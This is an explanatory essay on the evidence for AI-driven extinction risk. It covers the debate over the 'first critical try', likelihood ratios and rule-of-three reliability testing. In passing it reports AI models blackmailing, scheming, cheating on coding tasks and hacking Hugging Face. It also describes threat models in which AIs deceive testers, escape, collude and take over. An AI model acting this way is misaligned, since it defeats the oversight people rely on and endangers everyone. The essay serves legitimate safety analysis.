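# Why a civilization-ending catastrophe cannot be demonstrated before it happens, and what evidence can stand in for a demonstration

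## The demand for a demonstration, and the basic reply

A civilization-ending catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently prevents humanity from recovering. Scientists and philosophers discuss several possible causes, including all-out nuclear war, an engineered virus, a very large asteroid impact, and the loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so any estimate of its probability has to rest on evidence other than a count of past cases.

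People now argue about this most loudly in the case of AI. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) uses the post as an example of a number without data behind it. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has given odds between one in five and one in three. Other people give the possibility almost no weight, partly because nobody has shown such a thing happening. They want a demonstration, which in the strict sense means an observation of the catastrophe itself.

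### The demand

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the demand in a June 2023 essay on the website of the investment firm a16z. He called the position of those who fear extinction by AI non-scientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that the danger zone was near, and complained that the usual answer is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. Andreessen is right that failing to rule something out is not a reason to believe it. But he also dismissed the fear on a separate ground, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and therefore wants nothing.

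Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, relies on ordinary engineering to keep AI safe. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told reporters in Paris (Fortune, 2023). In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI to the first transatlantic jet, which nobody would have loaded with a thousand people without testing it first. Airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning, and LeCun expects the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died as a result of this trial and error.

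LeCun had not changed his position by October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also asked him about incidents that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes (the closed environments in which companies test agents) and called the incidents entirely preventable.

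Pinker objects to the method of the people who worry. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints a passage in which Pinker describes them as starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another, with no contact with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology or the history of technology. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the resulting scenarios "preposterous". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling the probabilities "moods with decimal points". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, a calculation that anyone with the same records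 could repeat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but considers human extinction by 2030 a fantasy.

The most careful version of the demand is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), from the AI company Mechanize. It responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will produce AIs with goals alien to ours, and that such AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory backed by evidence, and say that asking to see an unfriendly superintelligence "would be unreasonable". They consider a theory that yields predictions only about future superintelligent systems to be unfalsifiable in practice and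 closer to theology than to science. They also expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. Their evidence is that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

None of these critics requires a civilization-ending catastrophe to happen before they will believe one is possible, but LeCun and Mechanize do assume that a serious danger would first appear in a form that people can survive and fix.

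### Why trial and error fails here

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reply in *Existential Risks* in 2002. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and by whether the victims can recover. Where the threat covers all of humanity and recovery is impossible, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time will not work, so people have to anticipate the danger and pay the costs of prevention beforehand. Bostrom added that people learned to cope with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics and industrial accidents by meeting them repeatedly, and may find it hard to take seriously a type of disaster that nobody has witnessed.

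Bostrom's classification of risks also shows where the comparison with jets fails. A crash is final for the passengers, but investigators can still study the wreckage and change the next design. Even a genocide, Bostrom's example of a harm that is terminal for one people, leaves the rest of the world alive to know about it. A catastrophe that includes everyone leaves nobody outside it to learn from the error. Aviation-style learning can therefore work only on smaller failures. Whether AI will produce enough of those, or whether developers get only one try, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold, is a separate dispute.

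Suppose, then, that some people warn that a technology could end civilization, that others want to see it shown, and that humanity goes ahead.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to change their mind, though people might briefly understand what was happening before they died. Pinker quotes an ending from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI appears to be a success and helps bring about cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, but in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons and most people die within hours. Pinker finds the story incredible, but the point here doesn't depend on whether it is plausible. A sceptic living through it would get the demonstration too late to act on it. If a catastrophe spared some people but took away their means of recovery, the survivors could learn that the warning had been right, but they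 could do nothing with the knowledge.

If the catastrophe does not happen, there may never have been any danger, or the danger may have been real and disaster avoided by chance. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that physicists now know did not exist. Bostrom still counts the test as a risk that humanity took, because there was some probability of disaster given what was known at the time, and people can only decide using the knowledge they have. When the danger is real, people can still escape it by chance. Someone who plays one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver survives five times in six, and surviving does not show that the revolver was empty. Survival is still some evidence of safety, because it is more probable if there was no danger than if there was. How strong that evidence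 is when the observers' own lives depended on the outcome is disputed, in a debate about what is called the anthropic shadow.

A person who gives a danger no weight until somebody demonstrates it will therefore hold the same opinion whether the danger is real or imaginary, until it is too late for opinions to matter. A listener can learn nothing from that opinion about whether the danger is real.

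### Evidence short of a demonstration

Losing the demonstration does not mean losing all evidence. Indirect evidence is any observation, short of the catastrophe, that is more probable if the danger is real than if it is not, or the reverse. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The rule for using it is simplest in terms of odds:

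odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then observe something that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 19, which is 3 chances in 22, or about 14%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 1,000 situations look alike to this person, and 50 of them involve a real danger. The observation turns up in 60% of those 50 and in 20% of the other 950.

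| | Danger real | Danger not real | Share with a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Observation turns up | 30 | 190 | about 14% |
| People look and it does not turn up | 20 | 760 | about 2.6% |

As the bottom row shows, if finding something would raise the probability, then looking properly and not finding it must lower the probability. Someone who counts every possible result as confirmation has no evidence. In this example, a single observation still leaves the danger improbable. A second one, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to about 32%, but two reports of the same incident count as only one observation.

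In practice people disagree about the ratio, and often about which rival hypothesis to put in the denominator. As Barnett and colleagues recount, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour in support of their theory that AIs have alien drives. The list includes blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, and on that comparison the list counts in their favour. Barnett and colleagues compare it instead with the theory that AIs pick up recognizably human drives. Blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all things people do, so on this comparison the list counts against alien drives. Barnett and colleagues seem right, but their point is about where the bad behaviour comes from,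 and a very powerful AI with the worse human motives would still be dangerous. Their better argument is that millions of people use these systems every day, in situations the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity.

LeCun's comment on the Hugging Face incident also amounts to a claim about a likelihood ratio. If careless sandboxing would lead to such a break-in equally often whether or not advanced AI endangers civilization, the ratio is one and the incident shouldn't change anyone's mind. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why the incident was more likely if the danger is real.

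### Claims that could fail along the way

This partly answers Andreessen's questions. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction that everyone will die, but the theory behind it may also make predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and people could see those predictions fail.

In 2022, Marcus pointed out that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. In a long argument with Pinker, Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved the problem easily. Alexander's public prediction could have proved wrong, so its success supports one premise of the case for danger, that AI systems keep getting more capable. But the result is equally consistent with the view that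 the same progress will end well.

Mechanize wants that separation, and its criticism has force here. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models friendly, and explained afterwards that their theory had allowed for it all along. If a theory leads us to expect friendly behaviour now whether or not disaster follows, then friendly behaviour is evidence neither for nor against it. Its defenders would have to name in advance some other observation that would differ depending on whether disaster follows.

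However, the lack of a test does not favour the sceptic by default. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything anyone can observe before the catastrophe, those observations cannot favour either one, and each person keeps the probability they started with. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. That is right, because people have long experience of coworkers and cookies. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems much more capable than people, so a low starting probability of catastrophe needs its own argument.

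### The invented doomsday

Bostrom's reply is seriously limited because it works for any predicted doomsday. Suppose someone announces that the thousandth person to set foot on the Moon will set off the destruction of the Earth. No one has demonstrated this, no one could demonstrate it and then benefit from the lesson, and the safe landing of the first 999 people would not refute it. Every step of the reply applies to this claim, but there is still no reason to believe it.

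Critics of AI fears have made the point with less fanciful cases. The economics blog Noahpinion observes that one can argue that a great many technologies could cause an unforeseen catastrophe, including video games so absorbing that people stop having children, and even universal literacy. An essay on the AI apocalypse from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) refers to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because if any of the predictions had come true, nobody would have been left to compile it. But it does show that people readily make such predictions when there is nothing to fear, so the mere fact that someone has predicted a catastrophe should do very little to convince a listener.

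Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability, and leaves out supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and various religious doomsdays as too unlikely. It places the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in above badly programmed superintelligence, which many readers will find odd. No one could learn from any of these events afterwards, so Bostrom could not use the trial-and-error argument to decide which to take seriously. He had to rely on considerations about physics, technology and human conduct, and a case for taking AI catastrophe seriously has to rely on the same sort of considerations.

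## The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the case against trial and error specifically for AI, arguing that developers will get only one try at making the most powerful systems safe. He made the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, quotes the central passage. In it, Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first occasion on which a failure would be unrecoverable. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, partly out of exasperation with people who, he believes, keep answering a different argument. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.)

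### The premises

Together the two texts give an argument with six steps:

1. At some point AI systems will be able to kill everyone if they turn against people.
2. If that happens, nobody can correct the mistake and try again.
3. Before then, people can learn only from experiments that they would survive, which means experiments on AIs that could not kill everyone.
4. Any theory of how to survive the more powerful AIs therefore has to be generalized from experiments on weaker ones.
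5. Conditions change greatly between the two, in ways that matter.
6. When engineers take a design into conditions that they could not test, it often fails, even if they understand it far better than anyone understands AI.

Yudkowsky concludes that developers who use anything like present methods will almost certainly fail, but he does not consider the problem unsolvable. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, he says people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas were good. He also says developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand.

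Someone who accepts that AI will become this powerful can hardly deny that every earlier experiment will be survivable. The dispute is about how conditions change after those experiments and how often the change is fatal. Yudkowsky compares the problem to testing whether a person can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Even if the person's character stays the same, they can work out when stealing would pay. An AI that reasons correctly will likewise know during a test that it cannot overpower anyone. In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calls this a huge difference from other engineering, where a rocket, for example, does not try to find out whether it is on a test stand.

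A more capable AI may also have faults that weaker ones never show. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He reasoned that if this fault appears neither unusually early nor unusually late among the problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will first appear after AIs have begun to hide things. The researcher Sam Marks replied that AIs might start deceiving people before they were any good at it, which would give developers a chance to practise. The scheming by Claude Opus 4, which Yudkowsky and Soares list in their book, suggests that clumsy deception does come first, as Marks said it might. But if developers train away the clumsy attempts, they still have to find out whether the AI has stopped deceiving them or has become better at it.

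### Three failures

Yudkowsky's evidence about how designs behave in new conditions comes mostly from two space missions and a war.

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to fix a machine remotely does not make it as repairable as one within reach, because the next mistake may disable the means of fixing it. Plans to switch off or retrain a misbehaving AI have the same weakness, since they can deal with many faults but not with one that leads the AI to prevent its own shutdown.

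The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had vacuum chambers for testing, experience with earlier probes, and near-perfect knowledge of the relevant physics. It also had years to think about what might go wrong with a machine much simpler than a large computer program. All of this helped, and the mission nearly succeeded, but no ground test had reproduced those eleven months.

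France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. French commanders expected a German force to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the thinly defended Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses the case to show what it means to have no second try. He also uses it to show how experience can mislead, since French generals had drawn confident but wrong conclusions from the First World War. The forts themselves were not the mistake, because they did push the attack away from the stretch of border they protected.

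These cases are weak evidence for the sixth premise because Yudkowsky picked three failures. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, as with the Moon landing. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, observed in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, gave something closer to a failure rate. Of the cubesats (very small satellites, often student projects) launched up to about 2009, roughly half never made contact or went silent within days. Their builders were beginners attempting one of the easiest tasks in spaceflight. The same commenter guessed that a capable but carefree team would have about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on another planet or the Moon at the first attempt. These rates are far apart, and the cases do not show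 where between them AI belongs.

Yudkowsky mentions that French war games had suggested a German attack could come through the Ardennes, and that the high command ignored the result. He also discusses the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. One commenter reports that at least two people had described, in classified technical reports, how such a reactor could explode under the conditions that occurred there. The authorities judged a technical fix too expensive and had the manuals forbid the dangerous conditions, but the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow that rule. If this is right, exercises and calculations had revealed the fatal flaw in both cases before a disaster demonstrated it, but people in charge did not give them enough weight.

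### Many small tries inside a large one

Mechanize and LeCun expect AI to become safe one version at a time. Yudkowsky argues that such hopes rest on a fallacy of composition, which assumes that a whole has the same properties as its parts. He imagines a French official in 1929 who claims that France has more than one try at a war with Germany because its soldiers will have many tries at shooting German soldiers. A company can make a bad shoe and then a better one, but it cannot start again once its money has run out. Similarly, developers could recover from thousands of mistakes with particular models and still lose everything in the move to superintelligence.

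This argument rebuts the claim that the whole undertaking must be survivable because each small mistake is, but not the claim that small mistakes teach developers what they need to know. A founder who has already made a hundred pairs of shoes, for example, is more likely to succeed with a shoe company than one who has made none.

Some critics object to the word "first". They argue that general-purpose AI already exists and is too weak to overpower humanity, so developers will have made many attempts at safe AI before any system could kill everyone. In their view, the attempt with the dangerous system is better described as a last try. A commenter on the essay, apparently Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, wrote that one could just as easily call GPT-2, in 2019, humanity's first try at surviving AI.

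The best answer in the thread is that being first is a matter of degree. Kokotajlo contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit, when no earlier rocket had left the atmosphere, with a flight to the space station that differs from ten earlier safe flights only in its astronauts. A long series of survivable attempts is reassuring if the next attempt resembles them. But AI developers tend to change several things between models. Even if they changed very little, the AI's position could still change sharply, just as an employee who handles slightly more money each month will eventually hold a sum worth stealing.

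A stronger version of the objection starts from Carlsmith's point that an AI's chance of succeeding in a takeover would probably rise gradually from one system to the next, and that there may be no single moment at which it becomes able to win. An AI with a modest chance might act too early and fail, giving people a real takeover attempt to study. The AI would also be making its first attempt, in conditions it could not rehearse. How reassuring this is depends on whether AIs with poor prospects would wait, and on what people would do after a failed attempt. Byrnes doubts that a failure would lead to any lasting protection against the next attempt.

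### When one try is harmless

Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote his analysis, asks what the phrase "first critical try" adds to an argument. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they would learn nothing useful from discovering that it contained a deadly poison. Scientists who run a small experiment near a supervolcano are making one on behalf of humanity if there is any chance that the experiment could set off an eruption large enough to kill everyone. Sending the thousandth visitor to the Moon, in the invented prophecy, would be a critical try as well. Every existential risk has this form by definition. Having only one try is not a problem when failure is very unlikely, as it is with the water and the volcano.

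So there must be a separate reason to think that failure is likely. Carlsmith finds one in the need for practice. People who succeed at something difficult on the first attempt have usually practised in settings where less is at stake, but which resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. The worry about AI is that no such setting exists, perhaps because the AIs would be working to defeat the tests. Carlsmith insists that this is different from claiming that nobody can learn from the final failure, and that it needs its own defence. People can certainly learn from smaller failures, for instance by catching an AI in the middle of an attempted takeover.

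He also distinguishes being unsure whether something is safe from needing skill to make it safe. If the evidence about the volcano were murky, the scientists might put the chance of disaster at 10%. The experiment might still be safe however they ran it, in which case their competence would make no difference. Some decisions about AI may be similar. A company may be unable to tell whether its model is only pretending to be well behaved, even though its training method never produces such pretence. Releasing the model would then not cause a disaster, but the company would have taken an appalling risk given what it knew.

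### Four ways for AIs to be able to win

Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tries, to say when a first critical try would happen. Once AIs have this advantage, people can no longer rely on what AIs are unable to do and depend instead on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith describes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and each has its own first critical try.

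| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Carlsmith's view of the chances of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, with no help from other AIs | People can prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, and should try |
| Coordination | Several AI agents that are able to act together | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
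| Short-term correlation | Several AI agents that each seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from communicating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice and respond |

The first two kinds are connected. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop one superintelligent hacker, and a second AI to supervise an assistant that only another AI can understand. Each added guard makes it less likely that a single AI could take over, but increases what the AIs could do if they all joined forces. Carlsmith suggests limiting their opportunities to communicate, and relying where possible on humans, ordinary technology and AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to negotiate and find that they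 all do better by leaving humans out. In any case, he says, a plan to have AIs police each other still gets only one try, because everyone dies if the whole plan fails.

AIs that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster might make an attempt to seize power more promising for all of them, and seeing one AI try might persuade others to join in. Carlsmith adds that people may not know when a first critical try is happening, and that more critical tries may follow.

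### Enough, rather than anything

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's 2022 list within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said Yudkowsky often blurred this with a different claim, that they "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" beforehand. Christiano rejected that second claim and expected experiments to teach developers a lot.

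The same dispute continued four years later in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted quotations from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and a fourth researcher as examples of people answering a claim that the essay does not make. Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, found the quotations reasonable. He thought the real disagreement was about how much of what developers learn from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones, and that the essay has no argument that could settle it. In one reply's analogy, Alice asks whether the household will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob doesn't answer her question by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

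Another commenter reread the 2022 list and found that Yudkowsky does allow for gathering information but is extremely negative about its value. On that reading, Christiano exaggerated a little, and Marks, who had said only that Yudkowsky plays down trial and error, did not exaggerate.

Marks then restated his position that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done in advance with weaker AIs can lower it substantially. That work includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting the weaker AIs to do useful research. The essay had not changed his mind, because he had never denied that there would be critical tries.

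Kokotajlo attached numbers to the pessimistic side. If developers faced a single first critical try, with the usual human optimism as the only other handicap, he would give them about two chances in three. He expects several such tries, however, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. If each of *n* independent tries fails with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure is

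1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one third, the total probability over two tries is 5/9, or about 56%. If *p* were 5%, it would take 14 tries for the total to pass one half. These figures assume the tries are independent, which they may not be. If a method that gets through the first try is likely to get through the second, the total in the first example is lower than 5/9, and if it is certain to, the total stays at one third.

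Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure on the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%, after allowing for secrecy, how poorly anyone understands AI and, above all, the race between companies. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on good rules. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they show which quantities matter and suggest two remedies. Very realistic tests would give developers relevant experience before the critical try, and layers of monitoring would make a failure on the first try less likely to be catastrophic. Much of Kokotajlo's remaining hope rests on tools that read an AI's internal workings and might catch a bad plan early. One respondent doubted that a company would stop even then, for fear that a rival would catch up.

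One commenter, citing research on forecasting, argued that people can nearly always learn something from similar cases, and asked whether safety researchers at the leading companies find that lessons from one model apply to the next. People can study this now, partly through laboratory experiments on AI models. If the lessons regularly failed to apply, even between similar models, the pessimists' case would be much stronger. If they did apply, that would support the optimists, but less strongly, because none of the models compared could have overpowered humanity.

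Yudkowsky (2016) had raised this difficulty ten years earlier. When someone suggested to him that their disagreement about which problems would be hard was simply an empirical question, he answered that he was nervous about whether anyone could test it before the "mission-critical stage". He said that simple systems might show faults that the other person expected better prediction to fix. Even if that person was right, the world might end before the faults were fixed.

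A case for optimism has to show that developers will learn enough, not just list things they have learned. But Yudkowsky's comparison with space probes establishes at most that the change of conditions will be large. People who agree about the size of the change can still disagree about how often a change that large proves fatal.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The argument is easiest to follow when the failure is sudden. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter who may have been Barnett asked whether there is any extinction threat that wouldn't count as a one-try problem, and gave an approaching asteroid and very long-term global warming as test cases. He said the phrase adds nothing if it means only that extinction is irreversible.

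The most useful reply treated the asteroid as a deadline. If people need two years to build a deflection mission, fly it and see what it did, and the asteroid is seven years away, they have time for three attempts and can learn from the first two. With eighteen months' warning, they don't have time for even one. A shield close to the Earth would allow only one try, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. The number of tries therefore depends on how much time people have and how long it takes them to act and see the result. By this measure, global warming allows many tries. Yudkowsky thinks it is unlikely to kill everyone, but he regards it as a problem without save points, because the effects of each mistake are hard to undo.

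AI could cause a slow catastrophe too. In a comment under Carlsmith's analysis, one reader thought it more likely that people would first lose meaningful control without any AI or group of AIs gaining a decisive advantage. As AI became more capable, arrangements that kept humans in charge would lose out to arrangements that did not. People might be unable to stop this, or might fail to stop it even though they could. The reader wrote that people in this case could learn enough from what they saw along the way, but still expected that they wouldn't.

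The reply that a catastrophe cannot be demonstrated in advance is somewhat weaker if humans lose control gradually. A sceptic could then see much of what was going wrong, perhaps for years, so a warning about gradual loss of control should come with predictions that people can check during that time. If humans still firmly controlled their institutions after decades of using AI for nearly everything, that would be real evidence against the warning.

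Society might pass the point of no return without anyone noticing. Carlsmith quotes a scenario of Christiano's in which society comes to depend on automated systems until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Nothing has to go wrong on the day society passes that point. The collapse comes later, when a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off the first failures. The vapour in the Mars Observer's feed lines also built up unnoticed, over eleven months.

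How far apart failures need to be depends on how quickly people can recover from each one. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developers and copying itself onto servers in one country, and a second AI doing the same elsewhere, with neither knowing of the other. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may already have regained full control, but if it comes a few days later, they have to deal with both at once.

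## What testing without a failure can rule out

People have used AI systems billions of times without causing a civilization-ending catastrophe. Those who expect the technology to become safe through use treat this as evidence, and it is some evidence. Engineers worked out long ago how strong this kind of evidence is, because they have the same problem with aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose serious failures must be so rare that nobody expects to see one during testing.

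### The rule of three

Suppose a device fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent of each other. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

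*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a device is used *n* times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 uses without a failure the bound is 1%, because a device that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 uses only about one time in twenty. The chance that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

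The table shows how strongly 1,000 uses without a failure favour a device that never fails over devices that sometimes do.

| Failure rate of the rival device | Its chance of a clean record over 1,000 uses | Likelihood ratio in favour of the device that never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 |

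If a device completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can all but rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. We can't rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, because a device with that rate would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 99% of the time. This is enough evidence when a failure would do little harm, but not when it would kill everyone.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result with a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should then give it even odds of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is only about 9%. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs even odds of a million hours without a failure must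 essentially have believed, before the test began, that the program would run that long.

### A billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. This is a reasonable standard because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing that a system meets the standard takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units.

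In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli did the calculation for NASA with a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They can rarely afford more than ten units.

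One shortcut is to find and fix bugs, measure how fast the program improves, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would reach the target by removing 23 bugs, but they would have to wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Common faults turn up first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test would reveal.

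Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system should fail about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An input that is hard for one programmer is often hard for the others too. Testers also can't easily measure how often rare failures coincide. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together a thousand times more often than they would if they failed independently, and a test lasting 100 years would still probably not detect it.

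### Miles without a driver

Self-driving cars face an easier standard, because human drivers have far more fatal crashes than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

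The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. The run was not free of failures, since Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, but human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million of those miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers.

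So a long record can settle a question about safety if failures are frequent enough to count and tolerable while the record builds up. Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after it had decided by other means that the cars were ready. The evidence is also limited to the conditions the cars drove in. The cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Conditions affect human drivers too, who by Waymo's figures have serious crashes almost four times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The Phoenix record would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how the cars will do in a Minnesota blizzard.

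### What engineers rely on instead

Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so engineers need other grounds for confidence. The certification standard for airliner software that Littlewood and Strigini describe does not rely on a measured failure rate. Its drafters concluded that no available method could estimate such low error rates reliably, so they set out good practice in development and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance that passengers needed.

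By contrast, the British nuclear industry's guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well its makers had built it. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and testers can manage that many. Designers then had to add separate safety mechanisms so that the plant would not depend on the software being more reliable than that.

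Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The company makes this case before it releases a new configuration, then uses the crash record to check whether the argument was sound.

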